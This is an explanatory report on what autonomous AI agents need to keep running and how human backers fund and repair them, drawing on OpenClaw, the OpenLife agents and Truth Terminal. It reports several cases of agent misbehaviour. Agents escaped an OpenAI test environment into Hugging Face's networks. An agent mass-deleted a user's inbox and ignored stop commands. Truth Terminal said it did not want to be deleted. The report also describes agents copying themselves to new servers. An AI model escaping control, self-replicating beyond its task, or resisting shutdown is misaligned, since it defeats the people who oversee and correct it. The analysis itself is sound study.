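# Human backers and the survival of autonomous AI agents

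## What an AI agent needs to keep running

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can act over days or weeks without a person prompting each step. Most agents do tasks for an owner, such as sorting a mailbox or fixing code. A smaller number run on the open internet with no assigned job. Somebody launches them, lets them operate on their own, and expects them to cover their own costs as far as they can. That person may still send money, repair a crash or open a new account when a website closes the old one. Anyone who knowingly supplies an agent with something it needs to keep running is its *backer*. How much a backer matters depends on what the agent consumes.

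Much of the evidence comes from agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025 (*Autoreflection*, 2026). Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, acts without waiting for a prompt, and is most useful when it has access to everything, including mail, calendar, files, browser and chat apps. A major new version released in September 2026 changed installation, memory, scheduling and security (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026), but the basic arrangement has stayed the same. Like OpenClaw, later competitors such as NanoClaw and Hermes keep an agent's identity and memory in editable files.

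### A day of operation

A person might rent a virtual machine (a slice of a server in a data centre), install OpenClaw on it and set up one agent to look after a mailbox. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup to run six agents around the clock, each on its own rented machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. They call the person who configures the agent and controls its machine the *owner*, and the company that supplies the model the *provider*.

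The model has no clock of its own, so it relies on a timer in the Gateway, the part of OpenClaw that stays running on the rented machine. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, a schedule fires only while the Gateway is up. In early 2026 the periodic wake-up was called the "heartbeat". An ordinary scheduled job, the "Proactive check", has since replaced it, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains, but the usual interval is still 30 minutes, or 48 wake-ups a day.

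The Gateway then gathers the agent's *identity files*, the small text files that hold its instructions, persona and memory. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them: AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and tone, IDENTITY.md for the name, USER.md for facts about the owner, and MEMORY.md and dated logs for past events. The Gateway combines the relevant files into a prompt and sends it to the model. This is usually a *hosted model*, which runs on a provider's hardware and which the agent reaches over the internet. The provider can refuse service. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks in spring 2026. Five used hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the sixth used a smaller model on local hardware.

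The model returns text. Sometimes the text is a short code for "nothing to report", and the turn ends. Otherwise it is a request to use a tool, such as opening the mailbox, running a command or fetching a web page. The Gateway carries out the request, using a stored password or key, and sends the result to the model for another round. Answering a single email can take several rounds.

The agent also has to write a line or two in the day's log, because the model retains nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw's default instructions file of mid-2026, *AGENTS.md*, includes the line "You wake up fresh each session." The agent's only continuity comes from its files. Every few days it rereads the logs and condenses the parts worth keeping into MEMORY.md.

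Running an agent also costs money. Every reply and tool call uses the model provider, which OpenClaw's *API usage and costs* gives as the main source of cost. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the older manual page, estimates that a wake-up uses about 100,000 tokens if it carries the whole conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts from a blank conversation. At 48 wake-ups a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens with the history or 96,000 to 240,000 without it, before the agent does any real work. Services such as search add smaller charges. Brave, one of the search services an OpenClaw agent can use, charges $5 per 1,000 searches and gives $5 of credit a month, so an agent that searched once per wake-up would make 1,440 searches in thirty days and owe $2.20.

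The interval between wake-ups greatly affects what an agent costs to run. Masumori and colleagues at first set theirs to wake every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on starting the agent overnight only for it to go idle again. At three cents each, 288 wake-ups a day cost $8.64, while 48, or one every half hour, cost $1.44.

### The five needs

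An AI agent needs computing power, money, credentials and working code to keep running. If it exists in several copies, it also needs the copies to coordinate with each other. Each of these can fail in its own way, and some failures are much easier to recover from than others.

An agent needs **compute** from a small machine, which runs the Gateway and holds its files, and a very large one, which runs the model. If the small machine stops, the agent stops at once. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting messages in the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta. Instructions sent from a phone had no effect, so Yue ran to the computer to stop the agent, according to Krebs on Security. A stopped agent can resume later if the disk is intact, because the Gateway keeps its schedules in a database that survives a restart. If only the model is unavailable, the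 timer keeps firing but every call returns an error.

Running out of **money** stops an agent more slowly. According to a third-party copy of older OpenClaw documentation, openskynet's *model-failover.md*, when an account ran out of credit, the software set it aside for five hours and tried the next account or provider on its list. The wait doubled with each further billing failure, up to 24 hours. An agent with no credit left could therefore sit idle and resume after somebody topped up the account. In the current version, however, a scheduled job that keeps failing switches itself off, and OpenClaw notifies the owner. This is sensible for an assistant with an owner, but if the agent has none, nobody gets the message or turns the job back on.

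**Credentials** are the keys, passwords and tokens that let the agent use services. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found that a misconfigured OpenClaw installation can expose all of them to outsiders, including keys for model providers, tokens for chat bots, login secrets and signing keys. An agent that loses its mailbox password can still browse and write, but one that loses the key to its only model provider can do nothing, however much money is in the account. Replacing a lost credential is often harder than using it. Shapira and colleagues had to help their agents a lot to open email accounts, and Masumori and colleagues opened accounts for theirs because an agent cannot by itself obtain an identity, a wallet (a cryptocurrency account that belongs to whoever holds its secret key) or any standing with the services it uses.

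An agent also needs **working code**. In *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire, and a person had to notice, restart the job or trigger the wake-up by hand. An update that the researchers installed on 10 February fixed part of the problem. When a timer fails, nothing calls the model, so the agent cannot diagnose the fault itself. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from the same Northeastern University laboratory, gives a more favorable account, in which agents install missing software and repair a crashed mail connection at three in the morning. The paper also reports one agent that set up an email service over several hours of trial and error, but it calls reliable self-configuration the exception, and it is the more careful source. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so its failure rate describes agents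 of early 2026.

The software also changes while an agent is running on it. OpenClaw's repair tool converts old heartbeat settings to the new format only if they date from July 2026 or later. Someone who installed an agent in February and then left it unattended would have to do more than run the tool.

**Coordination** differs from the other four needs because nothing stops immediately when it fails. Two copies that don't share notes can do the same job twice or spend the same balance twice, and their memories diverge from the first wake-up. Communication only partly solves this. In OpenLife, one agent exposed a scam marketplace, and its warning saved the others from having to discover the scam themselves. But conversations between agents could also become self-reinforcing loops, and every message uses tokens.

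### What "copying an agent" can mean

People use the phrase "an AI copying itself" for two very different operations.

An agent can be copied by copying either its identity files or its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. An OpenClaw agent's identity files total about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the software is free to download. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill one terabyte, twenty million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the identity files would upload in a fraction of a second and the weights in a little over nine days. Running a model of that size also requires a cluster of specialised chips, while the Gateway needs only a cheap virtual machine.

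The UK AI Security Institute made this distinction in April 2025 in RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself. RepliBench deals mainly with weights but includes an "API only" case, in which the agent moves while the model stays with its provider.

An illustration from March 2026 shows how few steps the small kind of copying takes. Alice sets up an OpenClaw agent, names it BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her DigitalOcean login to create a server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, transfers SOUL.md and the other personality files, and starts the program. By morning there are two BobClaws with the same persona and aims.

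Alice supplies nearly everything in the story: the instruction, the login and the account that pays for the server. The second BobClaw also needs access to a model, which the identity files do not provide. OpenClaw keeps credentials, settings and past sessions outside the folder that holds those files, and advises users not to put secrets in backups of that folder. Somebody, or the agent itself, has to supply the credentials separately. Even then, the copy depends on a provider that can refuse to serve it, unless it runs on an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download. Copying the files therefore removes none of the five needs and adds a second set of bills. Copying the weights removes the dependence on a provider but requires much more hardware and money.

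### Two agents of equal ability

Two agents are equally good at writing code, earning money and persuading people. One is a *backed agent*, which a person launched on purpose and still supports. The other is *spontaneously misaligned*, meaning that its unwanted goals arose in training or in use without any human giving them to it. It has also gone *rogue*, meaning that it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and no human knowingly helps it to keep running. How much longer does the backed agent last, and which of the five supplies accounts for the difference?

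The two also differ in where their goals are. A backed agent's purpose can be a few lines in a text file. The version of OpenClaw that Masumori and colleagues started from told the model not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. They deleted that clause and described the agent as artificial life instead. Anyone who copies those files copies the purpose too. Goals that arose in training are in the weights, and 50 kilobytes of text will not carry them. If a rogue agent of this kind moves only its identity files, it has to keep calling its developer's own servers, or else hand its memories to some other model that may not share its goals. (Goals that arose in use could well sit in the memory files, and those would travel.)

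A rogue agent may at first run on its developer's machines, with its developer's keys, for as long as nobody notices. After that, it has to obtain the resources it needs on its own. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a *self-sovereign agent* as one that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources without ongoing human participation. Such an agent becomes self-funded once its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, storage and other paid services. A backed agent can fall well short of that and keep running, because its backer can cover the shortfall.

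How much a human backer helps an agent depends on which of its supplies tends to run out first, and on whether the agent could have replaced it without help. An agent running as a single copy needs compute, money, credentials and working code all at once, so it stops when any one of them fails and nobody repairs it. Suppose its money would last 90 days and its server a year, but a software fault that it cannot fix stops it on day 20. A backer who only sends money adds no running time, while one who spends ten minutes fixing the fault adds up to 70 days. The needs also depend on one another, since money buys compute, the agent usually needs a credential to spend money, and it cannot earn any while its code is broken.

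## Who counts as a human backer

Someone who sends an agent money and someone who restarts its crashed timer are both backers, even if only the restart keeps the agent running longer. The definition must also exclude most of the people an agent deals with.

A backer knowingly supplies at least one of the agent's five needs, so a fan who only reposts its jokes is not a backer. "Knowingly" means that the person knows they are helping an agent and that the help keeps it going. "Supplies" here means giving something, or selling it on better terms than the agent could get elsewhere. Someone who sells an agent a server at full price is not a backer, because the agent is paying its own way and another seller may take the order if the first refuses. When a company or foundation provides the support, the backers are the people who make its decisions.

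### People who resemble backers

A paid contractor can do the same tasks as a backer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions RentaHuman, a platform through which agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Someone who takes a job there to set up a server may know that the client is an agent, but they help only while it pays them, so the agent gets only the help it can afford. A contractor who keeps helping after the agent runs out of money becomes a backer.

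Customers also send the agent money, but they want something in return and leave if the work is bad. A single payment can be part purchase and part backing. If a man pays $500 for a $20 logo because he likes the idea of a free-living agent, the extra $480 is backing.

A backer knows they are helping an AI agent, while a deceived helper does not. For example, a help-desk clerk might reset a password for what sounds like a colleague, giving the agent a credential it needs, but only until the clerk finds out. Someone whom an agent persuades without deception can be a backer. Andy Ayrey, who created the chatbot Truth Terminal, told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf by being funny and hard to forget. Ayrey counts as a backer because he knew what was persuading him. An agent that starts out with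 no human help could gain some in the same way, without lying.

Companies can also keep an agent running without knowing it. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes agents that broke out of an OpenAI test environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, while their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI supplied a great deal of compute to those agents but was not their backer, because no human knew about this or approved it. A host that rents servers to thousands of customers without looking closely at them is not a backer either, even if some of those customers are agents.

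### Where the goals came from, and who keeps the agent running

Knowing who launched an agent or chose its goals isn't enough to tell whether a human backs it. A person can launch an agent with goals they chose and then abandon it, or look after an agent whose goals nobody chose.

| | A human knowingly keeps it running | No human knowingly keeps it running |
|---|---|---|
| **A human gave it its goals** | The six OpenLife agents, which Masumori and colleagues instructed and maintained | An assistant whose owner has forgotten it |
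| **Its goals arose in training or use** | Truth Terminal, arguably | The agents that entered Hugging Face's networks |

Truth Terminal is the debatable case. Ayrey trained it on about 500 megabytes of text, by Agnew's account, including many of his own chats with AI models. When he first switched it on, it wrote that it did not want to be deleted. Later, according to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, it posted a list of wants that included its own servers. Ayrey had chosen the training data, but the first statement unsettled him badly, which suggests that he had not planned it. It is an open question whether such statements express a goal or only imitate the internet philosophy in the training data. If they do express a goal, a human spent months supporting an agent whose goals no human had given it.

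A backed agent and a spontaneously misaligned one with no help sit in opposite corners of this table, top left and bottom right, so comparing them changes two things at once. If backed agents lasted a year and rogue ones a week, some of that gap might have nothing to do with backers, because a developer will search hard for its own escaped model, while nobody has much reason to hunt down a harmless art project. Isolating the backer's contribution would require comparing agents within a row, for example the OpenLife agents with the researchers involved and the same agents after the researchers had walked away.

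Agents can also change columns. An owner loses interest, or a rogue agent finds a sympathiser.

### The four levels of self-sovereignty

*Self-Sovereign Agent* breaks its definition into four properties. *Operational independence* means the agent works without anyone watching in real time. *Resource autonomy* means it gets and spends enough resources to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. *Persistence* means it can move or copy itself between machines, which makes it hard for any single party to shut down. *Adaptive capability* means it can change its methods and tools when its surroundings change.

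The second property covers only a "fixed" sponsor, so an agent that begs from a different stranger every month could pass the test, even though each of those strangers is a backer if they know what they are paying for.

The paper then arranges the properties into four levels. The last column of the table below follows from the paper's descriptions but is not part of them.

| Level | What the agent does for itself | What still stops it | What it still needs from a backer |
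|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with tools | Ending the process or revoking its credentials | Accounts, compute, money and repairs |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earns and spends enough to break even | Shutting down its host or closing an account that depends on a person's identity | Accounts, a replacement host and repairs |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on new machines and passes on its keys and memory | Closing copies faster than it starts them, or a change it cannot adapt to | Repairs |
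| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrites, tests and updates its own code and strategy | Nothing that one party can easily do alone | Nothing |

An agent therefore stops needing a backer's money at level 2 but still needs the backer until level 4. Level 3 can look like full independence for a while. If an agent has ten copies and starts two more each week while hosts close three, the last copy disappears after ten weeks. If it starts four a week instead, the number of copies grows. But all the copies run the same software, so when a model provider changes its request format, a fault that stops one copy is likely to stop the rest.

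An agent also need not reach the levels in this order. One might learn to repair its own software long before it can earn enough to cover its costs. Another might have plenty of money and still stop because of a fault like the failed timers in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that owning a wallet does not make an agent independent of humans, because operators can still shut down the models and machines it relies on.

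No agent had reached level 4 when *Self-Sovereign Agent* appeared in April 2026. The paper attributes this to operating costs, which can exceed what an agent earns, and predicts that they will delay such agents rather than rule them out.

### Rogue and sovereign

In September 2026 Ball took up the same idea and distinguished it from going rogue. A sovereign agent pays its own bills, and its weights are not stored in any one place where a human could shut it down. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were rogue but not sovereign, since they made no attempt to copy their weights or find other machines, and somebody at OpenAI could ultimately have cut the power. An agent can also be sovereign without having gone rogue, if a person releases it precisely so that nobody can control it and it then behaves as that person hoped.

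Ball's standard for sovereignty is stricter than the one it builds on, from *Self-Sovereign Agent*. That paper's test is whether the agent can re-create itself on new machines, and it treats calls to a model as one more service the agent buys. An OpenClaw agent that moves from server to server while calling a hosted model could reach level 3 by that standard. Ball restates the requirement as being able to move the model's weights, which the OpenClaw agent can't do because its model stays in the provider's data centre. A backer may need to supply only a cheap server and a paid account under the looser standard, but under the stricter one would have to supply weights and the hardware to run them.

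Calling an agent "rogue" or "sovereign" does not establish whether it has a backer. Most backed agents today are neither rogue nor sovereign. A sovereign agent could have admirers who keep sending it money, but it would continue to run if they stopped.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024 and became famous that autumn as the first AI millionaire. Descriptions of it differ on who was in charge. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls it an autonomous chatbot that independently manages its X account and its own cryptocurrency wallet, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes it in much the same way. Statements by Ayrey, its creator, contradict both papers.

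Ayrey told Agnew that he selected among branches of the model's output and steered it towards novelty. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he said the tweets were the agent's own, but that he filtered them before they went out. According to a post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, he also managed the wallet and promised to leave the agent's token holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. The same page describes the agent as able to produce only text and memes, with no means of trading. Ayrey also modified its code and could have ended it at any moment, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). These roles cover code, credentials and money. Judging by the people around it, Truth Terminal was a level 1 agent.

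The $50,000 came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sent it in bitcoin in July 2024 after bargaining with the bot in public. According to MDZ, which gives the most detailed account of the transfer, the model made up a wallet address when Andreessen asked for one, and money sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. The first purchase was access to an image generator, for $1,000 paid to Ayrey himself. MDZ tells the story with relish, and the detail about the invented address may be embellished, but a wallet created by a human fits what Ayrey has said about managing it.

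Andreessen counts as a backer of Truth Terminal only in a weak sense, as a one-time donor with no further part in keeping the agent running. He knew he was dealing with a bot, and Protos argues that he also knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey. But Truth Terminal had already been running for weeks without the grant, and it did not need an image generator to survive. The grant was a reserve that Ayrey could draw on if the agent ever ran short.

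Somebody else then created a memecoin called GOAT in response to Truth Terminal's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and people sent tokens to the bot's wallet. By October the wallet's holdings were worth over a million dollars. The people who donated tokens were small backers if they meant to support the agent. Those who only bought GOAT for themselves were not backers, although their buying raised the value of the wallet's holdings.

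*Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the agent's overall management. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to take these over, with authority to hire staff and buy processors, and said the aim for the year was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity". Moving an agent from one man's control to a board's makes its support more durable, because a foundation can continue after its founder loses patience, but it does not make the agent sovereign. MDZ later put the agent's earnings at $66 million and said it cannot spend any of the money because it has no legal standing.

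### A launcher who stops paying attention

Suppose a woman launches an OpenClaw agent in March, puts its server and model bills on her credit card, and has stopped checking on it by May. The charges continue every month. She is still a backer as long as she knows about the payments and could cancel them, even if she has lost interest in the agent. Once she has forgotten the agent altogether, it is unsupported, even though she still pays its bills.

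A bank statement looks the same whether the person paying for an agent remembers it or has forgotten it, but forgotten support lasts only until something goes wrong. When the card expires, someone who remembers the agent can enter a new number. If she has forgotten it, the payment fails, she doesn't read the notice the software sends, and the agent stops.

She might instead have put $200 of credit in the agent's account on the first day and given up her own access. The credit would last about 139 days at the earlier example's $1.44 a day for half-hourly wake-ups, with nothing set aside for the server. She would have been a backer only on the first day, because after that she could no longer withhold the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls this "launch-and-detach" and associates it with level 4, where the agent can replace what it spends. A detached agent at level 1 would run down its credit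 without replacing it.

Some builders deliberately give up control of their agents, but less completely than they suggest. One developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues had put an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The developer could not get into the agent's email or X account, but described a system of keys that lets a single holder, a group or a vote govern updates to such agents, so whoever holds the key can still supply repairs. Another interviewee said that most agents collapse once someone cuts off their data feeds or access to a model. A third, whose team had not launched the token connected with its agent, accepted legal responsibility anyway because "we control its liveliness". That is a developer's view of the law, not a court's, but it assigns responsibility to the same people this definition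 counts as backers, those who can keep the agent running.

### Why people launch such agents

Research is the best-documented motive, because researchers publish. Masumori and colleagues wanted to study artificial life, and Shapira and colleagues wanted to see how agents fail. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts more open-ended experiments of this kind and compares them with the early days of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web. Research support tends to have an end date, as it did for OpenLife.

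The same paper argues that independence is valuable to people who want profit because platforms can wipe out the income by suspending an account or changing their rules. It sketches three ways to divide the earnings when an agent has copies: each copy keeps its own wallet, all of them share one with the developer, or each pays the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. The paper predicts that the arrangements that pay the developer will appear first. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the funds. The argument is plausible, though it rests on reasoning about incentives and not on a survey of developers. It implies that a profit-seeking backer will leave when the losses look permanent.

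Backers motivated by art or ideology may be more stubborn, since losing money need not put them off. Ball reports having met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see this as performance art, while others believe fanatically that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. Ball gives no names, numbers or dates, and uses the anecdote to support an argument that such agents are inevitable. The anecdote is good evidence that some people say this in private, but poor evidence of how many there are, and no evidence that they would still be paying for servers and fixing timers six months after the release.

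In practice, backers' motives are mixed. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) places Truth Terminal somewhere between performance art, freewheeling alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme.

Hu and colleagues conducted the only systematic interviews, speaking to 13 people involved with agents on blockchains for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was distrust of other people. One interviewee thought that AIs would not trick people as humans do. Another said that investors feel safer when an agent holds the keys, because no human can then sell off the tokens and vanish. Others disliked the concentration of power in centralised systems. The study also lists privacy and resistance to censorship as motives.

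This evidence is limited. The researchers found many of their subjects through earlier subjects, which tends to bring in people who think alike. Several subjects worked for companies that sell the infrastructure, for which "We want nobody to have to trust us" is also a sales pitch. The study appeared in 2025, before OpenClaw made it easy for hobbyists to launch long-running agents, so it does not cover the people who now run them at home. Its subjects also explained why they put agents on blockchains, but not why anyone would keep one running.

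If the answers are sincere, though, some backers have a reason to give up the access they would need to repair the agents they launched. When investors trust an agent because no human can alter it, they trust it less each time a human steps in to fix it.

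## Money: how long funds last and what agents earn

Sending money is the least intrusive way to keep an agent running, since the sender doesn't have to change its code or hold its passwords. How long the money lasts depends on how much the agent spends and earns.

### Break-even and runway

An agent pays its own way when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its costs over the same period. *Self-Sovereign Agent* splits those costs into five:

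> expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the price of calling the model. Tools are outside services, such as a paid search engine, and cloud is the rented machine and its storage. Transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. Retries are failed calls and attempts, which cost money but produce nothing.

An agent below break-even lives off its reserves. Its *runway* is the time it can run before they are gone:

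> runway = reserves ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

Sami, the first of the six OpenLife agents, started on 27 March 2026 with $600. It writes about its finances on several sites, under variants of its name. It reported that after seven days it had $499 left and had earned nothing (sami openlife, 2026, *Week 1*). It had spent $101, or about $14.43 a day. At that rate, the remaining $499 would last another 34.6 days, until about 7 May.

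A cheaper model makes an agent's funds last longer. An agent that posts as solido had only $30, so it ran on a model that its provider offered for free. This removes the inference cost while the model stays free.

### Who paid for the OpenLife agents

Masumori and colleagues gave each of their agents a fixed balance of $600. Every model call reduced the balance, and an agent counted as dead when its balance ran out. The researchers wanted each agent to earn its survival, but none earned enough. On 9 May, two days after Sami's money would have run out at its first-week rate of spending, they began giving each agent $15 a day, which they called a basic income. For six agents, that comes to $90 a day, or $2,700 over thirty days.

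The paper follows the agents to mid-June, about twelve weeks after Sami's start, and reports no permanent stops. The allowance kept all six going, so the paper doesn't show which would have lasted longest alone. Sami's own $600 would have lasted about 42 days, but Sami was still publishing on 2 August, its 129th day. Money from backers therefore roughly tripled its running time, unless Sami would have cut its spending sharply as its own money ran low.

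The researchers blame the shortfall partly on their own software, which was not yet good enough for long stretches of self-directed work, and partly on the fact that agents have almost no way to earn money online. They improved the software during the run, but the lack of ways to earn remained. They also found that models that competently solve the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help them survive.

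The only earnings in the paper are $5, from a stranger who bought a short book Sami had compiled from twenty of its essays. *170 Essays, 1 Sale* (samiopenlife) dates the sale to 14 June. At Sami's allowance of $15 a day, the sale paid for eight hours. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports six sales by 2 August, for $30 in all, at least three of them to the same reader. That is 61 cents a day over the 49 days from the first sale, or 4% of the allowance. An agent with $600 in reserve and costs of $15 a day can run for 40 days, and Sami's book income would extend that to just under 42.

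### Sami's $2,370

Sami's own posts give much larger figures. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife describes a budget of $30 a day and one paid job, a bot Sami built for a client in Sami's second week. The paper does not mention this job. It calls the $5 sale the first income an agent earned on its own, outside any task the researchers had assigned, so the $50 may have come through the researchers.

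The same post lists what else Sami tried. It wrote for the programming site dev.to for about thirty days until the site banned its account. Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, also suspended it. NEAR Agent Market, where agents bid for jobs, rejected every bid, and a listing on another agent marketplace brought no work. GitHub had already banned its account in the first week. All of these channels failed within about forty days, leaving Sami almost nowhere to sell anything.

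The reported budgets do not agree with each other:

- At the start, sami openlife (2026), in *$600 to Live*, gave the terms as $600 for thirty days, or $20 a day, after which the agent had to earn its living or shut down.
- On day 58, samiopenlife, in *What $15 a Day Buys You*, put the budget at $15 a day and the total so far at $870.
- On day 79 the figures were $30 a day and $2,370.

The $20 is the original balance spread over a planned month, and the $15 matches the researchers' allowance. The $30 doesn't match any figure in the paper. Neither total was metered. Both are the daily budget at the time multiplied by the agent's age, since 58 × $15 is $870 and 79 × $30 is $2,370. Sami had already reported the $2,370 on day 75, in samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*. Going from $870 on day 58 to $2,370 on day 75 would have taken $88 a day, almost three times the $30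 budget.

A better estimate from the paper's figures is $1,140, if Sami used up its $600 by 9 May and then spent its full $15 daily allowance on each of the 36 days to 13 June. If somebody doubled the allowance to $30 right after day 58, the total is $1,455. With earnings of $50, the backers would still have covered more than 95% of either total.

That bill covers only inference. After the GitHub ban, one collaborator set up a replacement code server for Sami within hours and another gave it a rented machine, so backers paid the cloud cost too. On its sixth day Sami joined Their Inc., which builds infrastructure for AI agents, according to sami openlife in *Day 6*. Masumori, the paper's lead author, is affiliated with the same company.

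The researchers did not walk away from the agents, and in June Sami itself wrote that "Someone else funds the API calls." A popular version of the story leaves all of this out. In Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, the researchers hand out the money and leave, five agents go broke, and Sami supports itself with freelance work and book sales. Enterprise DNA warns that it relied on a single thread on X. Some of the other five agents may have stopped after mid-June, where the paper ends, but Sami's $30 of book sales by August would have paid for two days of operation.

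### An agent in Poland and the market it sold to

In August 2026 an experimenter in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet with 21.5 USDC (a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar) and the job of paying for itself. The experimenter reported on Manifund, a site where people ask donors to fund projects, that the wallet held 22.61 USDC after about a month, so the agent had earned $1.11. The server cost about $10 a day.

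The wallet grew only because the experimenter paid for the server separately. If the agent had paid, its 21.5 USDC would have lasted a little over two days.

The experimenter puts the agent's costs at roughly 125 times its income, but thirty days at $10 a day cost $300, or 270 times the $1.11 it earned. A factor of 125 would fit a run of fourteen days, or a server at $4.60 a day. The income figure is more reliable than the server's price, because anyone can check the wallet's balance on the blockchain, while the price is the experimenter's estimate. Even at $1 a day, the server would have cost 27 times what the agent earned over the month.

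The agent never sold anything, but the quality of its work does not seem to have been the problem. It entered fifty bounties, which are rewards for completing a specific task. Nobody rejected an entry, and it took first place twice, once against 128 people. The experimenter's own twelve programs on Apify, a marketplace for software tools, also failed to attract any users.

The experimenter then looked for buyers in the registry of x402, a system that lets one program pay another automatically. On 21 August the registry had 15,155 listings, with about $32,000 of sales over the previous thirty days. One gift card service took 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. Ten days later the registry was down to 14,441 listings.

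Without the gift cards, about $10,240 a month remains. At the Polish agent's $300 a month, that would keep 34 agents running if they received all of it. Agents can also sell through other channels, so they may earn more than this. But OpenTask, another marketplace in the experimenter's count, had 290 agents offering services and had never recorded a contract.

Sami and the Polish agent are single cases, each with its own set-up and people behind it. The Polish experimenter also points out that one failure is not enough to tell whether the market or the agent was bad. Sami ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer a leading model by the end of 2026.

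### Other attempts

Other builders report similar results. *Day 15*, a builder's diary on dev.to, describes an agent that started with no money and no accounts in a human's name. It woke every two hours on a tiny server and had earned nothing after forty runs. Wren Collective, an agent-run business, tried to sell a £5.99 manual on running agents. One of its plans for finding revenue was to wait for its human operator to unblock the tools for taking payments.

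Some agents have done better. AI Village, a project that lets the public watch a group of agents at work, reports that its agents made $200 in 2025 by selling their own merchandise while humans were shut out of their chat. The customers were often the project's viewers, an audience that an unknown agent would have to find. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post and $29 a day, nearly twice Sami's allowance. It is the highest reported income here from ordinary work, but also among the least well supported, because it comes from the builder's own post and covers only one week. The paper does not give the agent's costs.

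Tokens have brought in far more, as Truth Terminal's wallet showed. But most crypto agents depend on issuing a memecoin, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, and a single change in a platform's rules can end that income.

### When somebody hands the agent a job

These agents had to find their own customers. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, removes that step by giving AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

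When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, the figure *Self-Sovereign Agent* relied on. The best published rate before the latest update, in July, was 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1% for the same update. No result has been published yet for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

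Comparing this with break-even requires a price per project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. If a client pays the full price for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, an agent's average income per attempt is $600 times the automation rate.

| Model | Automation rate | Budget limit per project | Average income per attempt |
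|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $37.50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $50.00 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $94.80 |

Opus 4.8 would just cover its costs even if it spent its full limit on every attempt. Fable 5 does better work but would lose $55 per attempt at its limit. The Center set the limits high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects, so actual spending was lower and Fable 5 may have been above break-even too. Other assumptions in the calculation favor the agents. It assumes that they succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and that clients pay a machine what they paid a professional. It also leaves out the effect of bad reviews, which could come from the roughly eleven in twelve clients who would receive unusable work from Opus 4.8.

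By mid-2026, the best agents were close to break-even on work that people gave them, while agents that had to find their own work earned a few cents or dollars a week. Much of the difference must come from the difficulty of finding clients, opening accounts and getting paid. A backer can help with all three without contributing their own money. For example, someone with an established freelance profile could pass jobs to an agent and hand over the proceeds.

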